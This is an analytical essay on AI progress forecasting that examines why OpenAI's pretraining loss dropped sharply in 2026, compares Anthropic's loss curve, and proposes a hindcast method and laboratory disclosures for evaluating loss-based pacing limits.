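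Run size is a more promising explanation, because one developer's runs can jump in size even while the world's compute grows smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language-model runs grow about 5× a year. At that rate, OpenAI's runs would have grown 17× over the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would account for nearly all of the 20-fold gain. It is hard to believe that algorithms contributed so little, so OpenAI's runs probably grew more slowly than the industry trend, or the true gain was larger than 20×.

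The few details that laboratories have disclosed suggest that training runs were smaller than many people assumed. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of ability, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, but someone replying in the same thread points out that "most" may not include the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁶ is only five times as much. Growth of 5× a year since March 2023 would have brought the largest runs to more than 100 times GPT-4's compute. If the leading Claude models did use less than 10²⁶ FLOP, run size alone can't explain their progress.

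### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes the most ordinary explanation as a default hypothesis, without insisting that it is true. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then use compute it had not been using for pretraining to train a few progressively larger models in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

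The loss data fit this account rather well if we count only record-setting models. Loss fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.876 with GPT-4.5, or by 0.04 to 0.05 a year depending on which 2022 release of GPT-3.5 we start from. It then fell by 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. By this measure, progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, not 7. Most of the break arises because OpenAI released several models between those two whose base models were weaker than GPT-4.5's. Those models may still have been more efficient, since GPT-4o was far cheaper to use than GPT-4.

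The account combines two mechanisms with different consequences for forecasters. If loss fell mostly because runs grew larger after a pause, the right input is run size, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up with the compute it can afford. If loss fell mostly because OpenAI applied a backlog of unused research, methods may have improved steadily all along, with time or with research compute, and only their adoption was sudden. A time trend could then be right about the pace of discovery but badly wrong about any particular model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect the same pattern after a deliberate limit on loss, because companies would keep finding better methods and could catch up very quickly when the limit ended.

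Better data is another possibility. Patel and Han found that data saved more compute than model design did in small runs, but they argue that design work mattered mainly because it made large runs possible, by stopping training from breaking down as models and clusters grew. If so, the design work of 2024 and 2025 would have shown up only when OpenAI did a large run. Data gains don't fit either forecasting model neatly, because they should follow research effort if they come from laborious filtering, but should follow the amount of compute used to generate text if they come from synthetic data.

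Part of the measured improvement might also come from the test set. OpenAI's held-out text is its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code than earlier ones did. If the test set also contains code that AI models wrote, related models would predict it more accurately. If these effects explain the break, it doesn't reflect general efficiency, and neither forecasting model has failed. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's objection. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This makes a problem with code in general less likely, but it can't rule out a peculiarity of OpenAI's codebase.

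Finally, AI may have sped up the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that abilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The investigators think automation probably explains well over half of why the faster pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. If automation also caused OpenAI's break, a time trend and an experience curve based on compute will both keep underestimating progress.

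The timing is evidence against automation as the cause of the initial drop, because a model finished in March 2026 after three or four months of training relied mostly on research from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Automation is a more plausible explanation for the later models. Results from 2027 should help distinguish between the explanations. If automated research is the cause, loss should keep falling at roughly the 2026 rate or faster, but if the cause is a backlog of compute and ideas, the decline should slow as the backlog runs out.

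### Anthropic's curve

Two weeks after OpenAI published its pretraining losses, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's in reply to Pachocki. The rates of change are roughly comparable between the two companies, but the levels are not.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
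| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Loss for Anthropic's released models fell by about 7 per cent a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at a rate of roughly 10 per cent a year from there to Fable 5.2. That change is modest, although 机器之心, which reports these values, describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell by 2 to 3 per cent a year before its break and by 17 per cent a year after it. Anthropic had no long pause and no comparable drop, which supports the view that OpenAI's break was largely a recovery from its own pause.

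The internal models complicate this because their loss fell at a rate of 20 per cent a year between August and November, faster than OpenAI's. That rate is based on only three models over three months, though, and Anthropic's chart shows no internal models from earlier years for comparison. Joining the internal points to the released ones would be a mistake, because it would count the delay before release as progress. Anthropic already had an internal model with about the same loss as Fable 5.2 before it released Fable 5.2.

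### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. The base models of GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, and o3's had a loss of 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the finished GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than any of them and scored 137. The three Claude Sonnets with a loss of 0.279 rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index.

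Ivanov estimated that, among the open-weight models, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. This is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) of the pace of the best open-weight models over the same period. If the result carries over to the leading laboratories, a forecaster using loss alone would miss about half of the improvement in ability.

Pretraining loss and ability improved at different times. OpenAI's loss was flat through 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models were improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures of ability. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's pace later doubled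 because it made the same shift to reasoning training a year after OpenAI. That could well explain part of METR's finding at Anthropic, but it can't directly explain a drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect that loss unless its products are added to the pretraining data.

### A fair hindcast for AI

Epoch AI's study of ability is a good template for the procedure. Epoch ran hindcasts on eight curves and checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve performed best. All eight curves were functions of the date, however, so the hindcasts could detect an acceleration but could not test what caused it.

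A test of the two models would need to compare at least five inputs: the date, run size, cumulative training compute, cumulative research compute, and research effort with AI agents included. Each should be used to forecast algorithmic efficiency rather than loss, because loss also depends on run size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a laboratory could measure efficiency. The laboratory uses the scaling curve of last year's methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match a new model, then divides that by the compute the new model used. The result is the compute-equivalent gain. In the paper's hypothetical example, a 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶, a gain of about 3×. The laboratory then trains a smaller model with the new methods at last year's run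 size of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain at a constant run size is 2.5×. Recording both figures would separate scale-dependent gains from the rest.

Forecasts should start every quarter from early 2024, so that some begin before OpenAI's standstill, some during it and some after the break. If they all started at the end of 2025, every steady model would be guaranteed to fail. Epoch AI judged its curves mainly on forecasts six months ahead, which is too short here. In the earlier example of a compute slowdown, the two models differed by a factor of only 1.4 after one year, so forecasts should also reach two and three years ahead. The score should be the error in log efficiency divided by each model's predicted error, averaged by laboratory because one company's monthly releases aren't independent tests. Each input-based model also needs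 two scores, one using the compute that laboratories later used and one using the compute that people expected at the time.

Laboratories would have to disclose:

- the pretraining compute and completion date of every large base model, including failed and unreleased ones, with reinforcement learning counted separately;
- each model's loss per character, which removes the effect of tokenizers, on several shared texts written after all the models' training data;
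- the scaling curve of each year's methods, from small runs up to the largest affordable;
- yearly research compute, divided between experiments and AI agents, and the number of research staff.

They should settle these measurements before anyone adopts loss as a limit. Kaplan's post warns that developers could make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, so data from after such a limit would be much harder to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host outside evaluators with access similar to that of staff. Because run sizes are commercially sensitive, these evaluators could run the hindcast inside the companies and publish only the errors.
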